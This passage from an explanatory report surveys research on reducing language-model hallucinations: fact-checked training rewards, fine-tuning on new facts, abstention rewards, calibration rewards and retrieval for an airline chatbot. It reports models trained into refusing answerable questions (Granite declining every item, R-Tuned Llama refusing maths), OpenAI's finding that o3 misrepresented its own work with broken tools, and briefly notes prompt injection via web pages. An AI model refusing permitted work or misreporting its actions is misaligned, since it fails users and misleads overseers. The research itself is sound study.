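This is a serious challenge, but it does not show that the methods fail at full scale. Amatya and colleagues tested Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method with a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small add-on to the model. They gained about one percentage point on biographies, where the original paper reported more than ten. Chen, Asai and colleagues had more success with a reward based on VeriScore, which cut Qwen3-8B's share of false claims from 61.9% to 40.6%. But their version also made the model's answers worse in general, lowering its score on a helpfulness test from 54.7 to 42.2.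 Similarly, the reproduction of an older method, FLAME, on a 70-billion-parameter model confirmed the gain in factuality but found a loss of helpfulness, contrary to the original claim.

I think training on checked claims can reduce false statements, but the size of the gain is uncertain and the loss of usefulness is easy to miss. The measurements also depend on the source used for checking. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, a bigger change than any of the training methods produced. More recently, researchers have tried to make the reward less noisy. For example, *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fact-check more weight when its verdict depends on a key piece of evidence.

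### Whether gains carry over to other topics

A model tuned on biographies may not become more truthful about other subjects. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used five preference methods to train two small Llama models, each on about 2,700 pairs of biographies. Almost all the methods improved the biographies written by Llama 3 8B. They barely improved its open-ended answers on other subjects, and its scores fell on short factual questions and on questions with a false premise. The largest drop in the study was 8.47%. Training seemed to have too little effect outside biographies, where it changed the model's choice of words less than a third as often as it did within them.

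Training on more topics seems to help. Gu and colleagues found gains on topics absent from their training set, and adding topics worked better than adding questions about the same topics. Their model also improved on biographies, which it wasn't trained on. The share of correct claims rose from 30% to 39%, although the model gave 28% fewer correct claims per answer. The choice of reward can also matter. Wang and colleagues' support-only reward cut the DeepSeek model's score on an unrelated, checklist-graded test from 6.4% to 1.7%, while their combined reward raised it to 9.5%.

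An airline should test a vendor's model on questions about fares and baggage before giving much weight to its gains on biographies or medical questions.

### Fine-tuning on company documents

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a business's own documents, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, may not stop it from inventing things, although businesses often hear that it will. The best-known evidence against that claim is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling the ones it already has.

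In one study, researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, many factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. The model answered each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. If the model never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. All the training answers were correct, so any harm came from the facts being unfamiliar to the model.

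The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned the unknown facts, it got more of the test questions wrong. After training on unknown facts alone until it had memorised them, its overall accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 43.2% after equally long training on facts it had sometimes recalled before. Even on questions it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, its accuracy was then only 55.8%.

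Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half the examples are unknown facts and the model learns them all, accuracy falls by about 4 points. The effect also appeared, more weakly, on question types that were not in the training data. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

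Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts. Early stopping is therefore little use to a company that is fine-tuning to teach the model new facts. The researchers also had some success replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", which is a form of abstention training.

The study used one model and short questions, but later work supports its main result. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small Qwen and Llama models. As the models learned 8,000 new facts, their accuracy on facts they already knew but had not seen in fine-tuning fell about 15 points from its peak. That accuracy stayed stable when the researchers fine-tuned the models only on familiar facts.

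They also found that self-distillation prevents most of the damage. This method penalises the model during training for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. So new knowledge need not cause hallucinations, but ordinary fine-tuning is a risky way to add it. A business that uses a vendor's fine-tuning service may not be able to use self-distillation.

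The two studies explain the harm differently. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for, which would explain why the effect spreads to other types of question. Kaplan and colleagues think that new facts mainly overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model which country each of a million invented places was in. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 when their names were random codes. A general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases, so this is good evidence for overwriting, at least for this type of fact.

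*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-4B could not reliably recall about a fifth of the factual claims in a public training set of example conversations. Removing those claims before fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims in the biographies the model wrote from 36% to 56%. But the number of supported claims halved, and the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4.

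None of these studies used company documents, but an airline's rules are the kind of facts a model is unlikely to know. If the airline trains its chatbot on them only briefly, the chatbot may not learn that cancelling a flexible ticket now costs €40. With longer training, the chatbot may learn the fee but get other things wrong, and the airline will have to train it again when the fee changes.

Fine-tuning for tone or format is less risky, as long as the examples don't require the model to recall unfamiliar facts. One way to avoid that is to put the relevant policy text in the prompt of each training example. Becker and colleagues do not count facts supplied in the prompt as knowledge the model needs, so such examples should teach the model to use the text rather than recite rules from memory.

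## Training models to say "I don't know"

Training on fact-checked claims is meant to make a model's answers more accurate. Developers can also train a model to answer fewer questions, so that it makes fewer mistakes without learning any new facts. They usually do this with reinforcement learning on questions that have known answers, and the results depend heavily on how many points the model gets for saying "I don't know".

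### How a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Many developers use it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and every answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

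Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If a group contains a correct answer, any abstention in it scores below average and becomes less likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. This reward can therefore make abstention rarer but not more common.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward based on whether the answer was right or wrong. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of word problems that have no solution, for example because a number is missing. Afterwards it did so for 8%, and the other three models did so for 1% or less. They call this loss the "hallucination tax".

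They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by deleting or blurring a necessary detail. "I don't know" earned 1 on these problems and 0 on the rest. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed version:

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Grade-school maths right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
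| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Practice on faulty maths problems also taught models to decline factual questions such as where all aliens are located. But Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics. A model that declined every factual question would score 100% in the third column, so the 99% does not show that the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones. Accuracy also fell more on harder maths, with the three Qwen models losing 7 to 10 points on one set of competition problems.

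A more basic limit of the method is that someone has to know in advance which questions are unanswerable. A stranger's birthday has an answer, but whether a model should try to give it depends on what that model knows.

### Three-way rewards

A three-way reward doesn't need such labels. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, answering gives an average reward of 2p − 1. This is less than r when p is below (1 + r)/2, so the model should abstain below that threshold. If r is 0, the reward is the net score used by AA-Omniscience, and the threshold is 50%.

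In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Before this training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. Training with a right-or-wrong reward gave the highest share of correct answers, 60.3%, but still left 39.5% wrong. Compared with that, the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by about 20 points, to 19.4%, and the share of right answers by less than 4, to 56.6%. The model abstained on the rest.

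When Wei and colleagues raised r from −0.5 to 0.5, the share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, but the share of right answers also fell by about 7 points.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examined this setting more closely with two smaller models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B. The multiple-choice questions came from MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The thresholds in the table come from the formula above, and each result gives the percentages right, wrong and declined.

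| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. At the other end of the reward range, Granite stopped answering altogether while Qwen still answered more than half the questions, so a reward that suits one model can make another stop answering.

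Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, but their figures for Qwen are less encouraging. Training with a reward of 0.3 removed about 17 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed at 38. Training with a reward of 0 removed 10 right answers and almost no wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could move any of these percentages by nearly ten points.

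The method also failed on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems when given the option, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training at −0.25, it never abstained. To produce more abstentions, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning at −0.5, that model abstained on 39% of problems. It gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems than the model without fine-tuning, but also 31 fewer right ones.

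Another option is to leave the abstention reward at 0 and raise the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li did this in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) with Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems. With no penalty, the model answered 11.4% of the problems wrongly. A penalty of 1 reduced that to 6.25%, with only one fewer right answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and got about 63% right, compared with about 89% with no penalty.

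Telling a finished model the penalty for wrong answers is simpler than training it to abstain and may help, but it is not a dependable substitute. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, stating penalties as high as 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that stating a penalty made leading models abstain more on obscure facts, though not enough. A single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated adjusted only weakly. The developer therefore largely decides how cautious a model is before a business buys it.

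### Why training can end in silence

The way GRPO scores answers helps explain Granite's 100% abstention. Suppose a model in GRPO training answers a question four times, giving three wrong answers (−1 each) and one abstention (0). The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training pushes the model towards abstaining, even if it would have found the right answer on the fifth or sixth attempt and could have learned from it.

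Once the model abstains all four times, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The group then provides no training signal toward answering, even if the model could have answered.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of the mixed groups that teach a model when to abstain. With batches of 64 questions, training under the three-way reward soon reached 100% abstention and stopped there.

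Their remedy, KARL, ties the reward to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one answer in the group is correct, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions get −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1. This reward alone would not help in the example above, because the group contains no correct answer and the abstention again gets an advantage of +1.73.

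The protection comes from an earlier stage of training, in which half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward. Wrong answers and abstentions then both earn 0, so the group in the example doesn't push the model toward either, and the model has time to improve its answers. The second stage applies KARL's own reward to every question. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions from NaturalQuestions and also tested it on BioASQ, whose biomedical questions it had not trained on. Each result again gives the percentages right, wrong and declined.

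| Training | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 39 / 4 / 57 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 58 / 10 / 33 |

KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model on both sets and far fewer wrong ones. It also gave many more right answers than the model trained with the three-way reward, especially on the unfamiliar biomedical questions, but made some extra errors. When the first-stage mixture had no right-or-wrong questions, accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell to 36%. When it had only those questions, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

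*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-way reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. If a group has two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, p̂ is 2/3 and the abstention's advantage falls from −0.30 to −0.63. This discourages abstaining on questions the model mostly gets right. In the earlier group of three wrong answers and one abstention, however, p̂ is 0 and the advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.73, so TIAR strengthens the incentive to abstain that causes collapse.

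TIAR's measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and scored models on F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions declined with the share of abstentions that were justified. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give, and had higher accuracy on 11 of 24. They ran the training only once for each method. A weaker version of the adjustment did worse than no adjustment, which also suggests that much of the variation is noise.

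*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough account of the collapse. It treats the model as first deciding whether to answer, where s is the probability that it answers. The reward's push on that decision is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% but only 0.001 when s is 0.1%. The same factor weakens the "anchor", a penalty for drifting away from the original model that developers usually add and expect to prevent such a collapse. Its pull therefore fades when the model almost never answers, which is when the anchor is needed.

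The theory requires two further conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, and the hard and easy questions must rely on enough of the same parts of the model that training on the hard ones affects how it handles the easy ones. Che and colleagues created these conditions with Qwen2.5-1.5B and a penalty for errors. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions it could answer well fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The collapse did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is strong evidence that this signal caused it. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and began to recover only after about 6,000 steps.

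The same analysis shows that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty size the developer chose. In a group with three abstentions and one answer, and a penalty of 9 for being wrong, the answer's advantage is −1.73 if it is wrong and +1.73 if it is right. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a mistake count as much as a success, so the model learns to answer once it is 50% confident instead of the intended 90%.

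The condition about losing points fits the other experiments fairly well. Before training, Granite on the medical questions and Llama on NaturalQuestions both gave more wrong answers than right ones. After training with an abstention reward of 0, they declined 78% and 54% of the questions. Qwen 3 4B and Llama with retrieved documents started with more right answers than wrong ones, and after training they declined only 16% and 24%. This is only suggestive, because weaker models ought to decline more anyway. Still, it gives developers a reason to be wary of training on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

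### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the software withholds low-confidence answers once the model is in use. This works only if training rewards accurate confidence.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an answer given with confidence q, it is:

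Brier score = (q − a)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer. If it reports 90% confidence in both, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. If it reports 50% for both, the average is 0.25. The model is then calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. If it reports 90% for the right answer and 20% for the wrong one, the average is 0.025.

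Like calibration error, the Brier score alone would reward a model for always answering wrongly with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for being right:

R = a − (q − a)²

The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model is rewarded for reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model is also rewarded for accuracy.

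Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. They removed some or all of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, RLCR reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 34 points.

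The results were weaker on six other datasets. The model trained with RLCR was slightly more accurate than the conventionally trained one and had less than half the calibration error, but that error was still 21 points. When the model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

RLCR can also reduce accuracy. Because p² is nearly flat close to zero, raising the chance of answering a hard question correctly from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points, compared with 0.1 under a right-or-wrong reward. Che and colleagues therefore give correctness more weight than calibration. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tackles the same problem by having the model also report confidence in its reasoning. The method penalises a gap between the two confidence figures when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.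 Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics, and the next table gives the results for two of them, with calibration error in percentage points. "Other tasks" covers factual questions and other kinds of reasoning.

| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, right-or-wrong | 66.6% | 32 | 47.2% | 48 |
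| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 16 | 51.0% | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 15 | 51.6% | 17 |
| Llama 8B, right-or-wrong | 59.5% | 35 | 40.5% | 53 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 29 | 42.1% | 28 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 25 | 43.3% | 19 |

RL-ARC improves on RLCR in every column, and on Llama it recovers more than half of the accuracy that RLCR lost. But low calibration error is not enough for deciding which answers to withhold. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every day is well calibrated but can't tell rainy days from dry ones. A more relevant measure is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On unfamiliar tasks, Lee and Lee report 69% for Qwen3-8B and 64% for Llama, but only 54% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. Withholding Qwen2.5-7B's low-confidence answers would therefore remove right and wrong answers almost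 indiscriminately.

Some evidence also favours training abstention directly. On mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained to abstain, with an RLCR-style model that abstained below a confidence threshold. The two approaches scored equally when errors carried no penalty, but their models scored better whenever there was one, especially if it was high. However, each of their models suits one level of risk. An airline could use a single well-calibrated model with one threshold for baggage questions and a stricter one for refunds, without retraining it.

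Che and colleagues' own version never collapsed in their tests. By the end of the 7-billion-parameter run, the model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. However, a small add-on read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the result does not show that the model could have stated its confidence in words.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Training a model to say "I don't know" also makes it refuse some questions it could have answered. The fall in accuracy exaggerates the harm because it leaves out the wrong answers the model avoids. The next table compares correct answers lost with wrong answers avoided per 100 questions, relative to the same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The last column divides the first by the second, which gives the error penalty above which the cautious model scores higher.

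| Study and training | Test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, three-way | CRAG with documents | 3.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, three-way | NaturalQuestions | 21.4 | 32.2 | 0.7 |
| Gao and colleagues, KARL | NaturalQuestions | 13.6 | 27.0 | 0.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, three-way | BioASQ | 27.0 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, KARL | BioASQ | 8.3 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
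| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty of 1 | Hard mathematics | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty of 10 | Hard mathematics | 25.7 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

In all but the last row, the caution is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. In the last row, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about 25 right answers and avoided only 3.5 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error matters at least seven times as much as a correct answer. Businesses weigh errors differently, and some also pay for each abstention, for instance by having staff take the question.

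Even when the overall trade-off is good, a model can decline questions it could have answered. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked a model again whenever it abstained on a logic puzzle, the share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its first refusals were evidently on puzzles it could solve.

Models over-abstain most on subjects outside their abstention training. R-Tuning, an older method, asks a model each training question many times, labels the ones it never gets right "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on those labels. After Wei and colleagues trained Llama this way on factual questions, it declined 91% of grade-school maths problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before the training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an R-Tuned Llama declined 88% of multiple-choice science questions. The same model without R-Tuning had scored 82% on them.

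Reinforcement learning transfers better, though not uniformly. Wei and colleagues' three-way model declined only 2.7% of the same maths problems and solved slightly more of them than before. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64% to 53%, and the model declined 28% of the questions. KARL kept accuracy at 62.5%. A model's low error count on one subject is therefore weak evidence of how many answerable questions it will decline on another, so an airline would have to measure that on questions about its own fares and baggage.

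## Answering from documents and web search

Training a model to abstain can stop it from inventing a cancellation fee, but the customer still needs to know the fee. Grounding can supply it, because the model answers from documents or web pages instead of from memory. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. It has five steps:

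1. Ahead of time, software splits the company's documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. It stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. When a customer asks something, the software computes an embedding for the question and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest. Many systems match keywords as well. In web search, a search engine does this work, and the model usually writes the search terms.
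3. The software puts the retrieved passages in the prompt, along with the question and an instruction such as "use only these passages".
4. The model generates an answer. The passages make a matching answer much more likely, but they don't rule out others.
5. The model adds citations, so that the customer or an employee can check the answer.

### What has to go right

A grounded chatbot can still hallucinate, although businesses are sometimes told otherwise. This can happen when retrieval misses the right passage, the passage is wrong, or the model misreports the passage or adds to it.

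Retrieval can miss a passage because the customer and the policy use different words. A passenger might write "my gran died and I can't fly", while the relevant page is about "compassionate travel". Embeddings handle this better than keyword search, but not perfectly. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with "tickets are refundable within 24 hours" and the next begins with "this does not apply to basic fares", the model may receive only the first and give an answer that matches the passage but is wrong for basic fares.

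Some questions need facts from several places. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks that includes a test of web search. Many of the test's questions take more than one step. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, so the model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up where he was born. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 3.4 searches per question but still answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined another 4%.

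Perfect retrieval doesn't help if the source is wrong, like the airline's old page with the €25 fee. The problem is harder when the folder contains both the old page and the new one, which lists a €40 fee. The two texts are almost identical, so their embeddings are too, and the software may retrieve either or both. Without dates in the prompt, the model has no sound basis for choosing between them. The airline can delete old pages, store a date with each passage, and state in the instructions which source takes precedence. If two current pages conflict, the airline hasn't settled its own rule, and the chatbot should pass the question to a person.

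A deployer has much less control over the web. It can limit the search to sites it trusts, but it can't correct errors on them. Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page to take over a chatbot that reads it. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions.

Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model can misread it or answer from its training instead. Suppose the passage says an airline's checked bag limit is 20 kg, but the model has learned a limit of 23 kg from many other airlines' websites. It may still answer 23 kg. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at the software company Vectara, reports that models add unsupported information or contradict the text even when given relevant context.

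A citation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Readers can easily catch an invented citation, such as section 7.4 in the airline example, by looking for it. They are less likely to notice when a chatbot cites a real page that doesn't support the claim, because the link works and the page is about the right subject.

*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested several legal research tools that drew on large databases of cases and statutes. Some vendors had advertised this kind of retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. The study counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

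Those rates are out of date because the models behind such tools have improved a great deal since, but legal retrieval is still difficult. A court decision can match a question closely and still be useless because a higher court overruled it or it comes from another jurisdiction. More recent public benchmarks include legal and medical documents, but they usually give the model the right document from the start. Their scores therefore leave out retrieval errors, and a law firm or hospital can't treat them as error rates for a complete product.

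### Questions the documents do not answer

Retrieval software normally returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them contains the answer. The model then has a prompt containing related text and an instruction to answer from it, so a passenger who asks about travelling with a parrot may get the rule for dogs.

According to OpenAI, its earlier models invented information when tools such as web browsing were unreliable. The company therefore trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with disabled or faulty tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. It then measured how often each model's response misrepresented what the model had done or worked out. With broken browsing tools, the rate was 61% for o3, the previous model, and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI asked about charts but removed the images, the rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

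The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. The broken-tool results probably make the model look better at handling gaps in a policy folder than it is, because a missing image or an error code is a more obvious sign of a problem than a plausible passage about dogs.

A deployer can reduce the problem by giving the model an approved reply for such cases. The deployer can also have the software pass a question to staff when no passage matches it closely enough. That check would catch a question about tax law, but perhaps not the one about the parrot.

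### How much search helps

OpenAI ran the same public prompts with web browsing on and off. The table, drawn from OpenAI's charts for the two settings, gives the percentage of claims with an error, first without browsing and then with it. "Concepts" and "objects" are the two parts of LongFact, and the biographies are from FActScore.

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
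| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors or more. It made little difference on broad concepts, where o4-mini's error rate rose slightly. This would make sense if models without search are already accurate on general subjects but often wrong about the details of particular people's lives. An airline's fares and baggage limits are more like biographical details than broad concepts, so retrieval should help a business's chatbot a lot.

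On all three sets, o3 with search made more errors than gpt-5-thinking did without it. Search removed o3's advantage over the smaller o4-mini on biographies, where o4-mini was far worse from memory but slightly better with search.

These rates may make search look slightly better than it is. The judge, o3, also checked the claims with a browser, so an error on a popular web page could mislead both it and the model. The prompts are also easier than real ChatGPT conversations, where search about halved the share of GPT-5.2 responses with an error.

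### Faithfulness and restraint are different skills

Answering from a document requires a model to stick to the text, even where its training suggests a different answer. This is a different skill from detecting gaps in its knowledge, which it needs when answering from memory. There is no obvious reason why a model good at one should be good at the other, and the FACTS results suggest that the two skills are largely unrelated.

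FACTS has separate tests for documents, memory, search and images. For the document test, FACTS Grounding, people wrote requests about texts of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. The model must answer using only the text. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the text supports every claim in the response. They also fail responses that don't properly address the request. For example, a model asked why revenue fell might reply that "the company faced challenges in Q3", which is faithful to the text but doesn't explain the fall. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

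The memory test has 2,104 short questions whose answers are on Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues kept it hard by using only questions that five open models had all got wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. The next table shows eight of the 15 models they tested in 2025.

| Model | Documents: passed | Memory: right | Memory: declined | Search: right | Search: declined |
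|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% | 2% | 64% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 5% | 60% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% | 13% | 78% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% | 1% | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 16% | 68% | 68% | 23% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 55% | 33% | 30% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 52% | 4% | 65% | 4% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% | 2% | 75% | 7% |

o3 got nearly twice as many memory questions right as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but passed the document test only about half as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never declined a memory question, even though it got more than a third of them wrong, and it had the best document score of all. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the document score and the share of memory questions declined is 0.05, which is practically zero. The correlation between the document score and memory accuracy is about 0.3, too weak to mean much with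 so few models.

Models that decline more questions from memory also seem to decline more when they can search, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two rates. This matters because searches can fail. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.1 Opus each answered 65% of the search questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 answered 32% wrongly and Claude 8%, because Claude declined far more of the questions it could not solve.

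None of these models is current, but newer results still show different leaders on different tests. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the memory test with 78.93% and the search test with 85.56%.

The judges make many mistakes, so a document score of 76% does not mean that 24% of the responses contained unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were faithful. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of the unfaithful responses and wrongly failed 17% of the faithful ones, while GPT-5 caught 68% and wrongly failed 27%. If the judges had the same error rates with every model, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78%. This figure is rough because the error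 rates surely vary between models, but the top scores may be much closer to the maximum than they look.

Google also runs the benchmark, and Gemini models do some or all of the grading in the three tests shown. Cheng and colleagues tried a mixed panel of judges from Google, OpenAI and xAI on the memory test. The ranking of the models stayed the same, which is some reassurance about that test but not about the other two.

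### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard tests the narrower skill of summarising an article without adding anything. Vectara sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, and it grades the summaries with its own detection model, HHEM. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate leaves out articles that a tested model declined to summarise, so Vectara also reports how often each model produced a summary.

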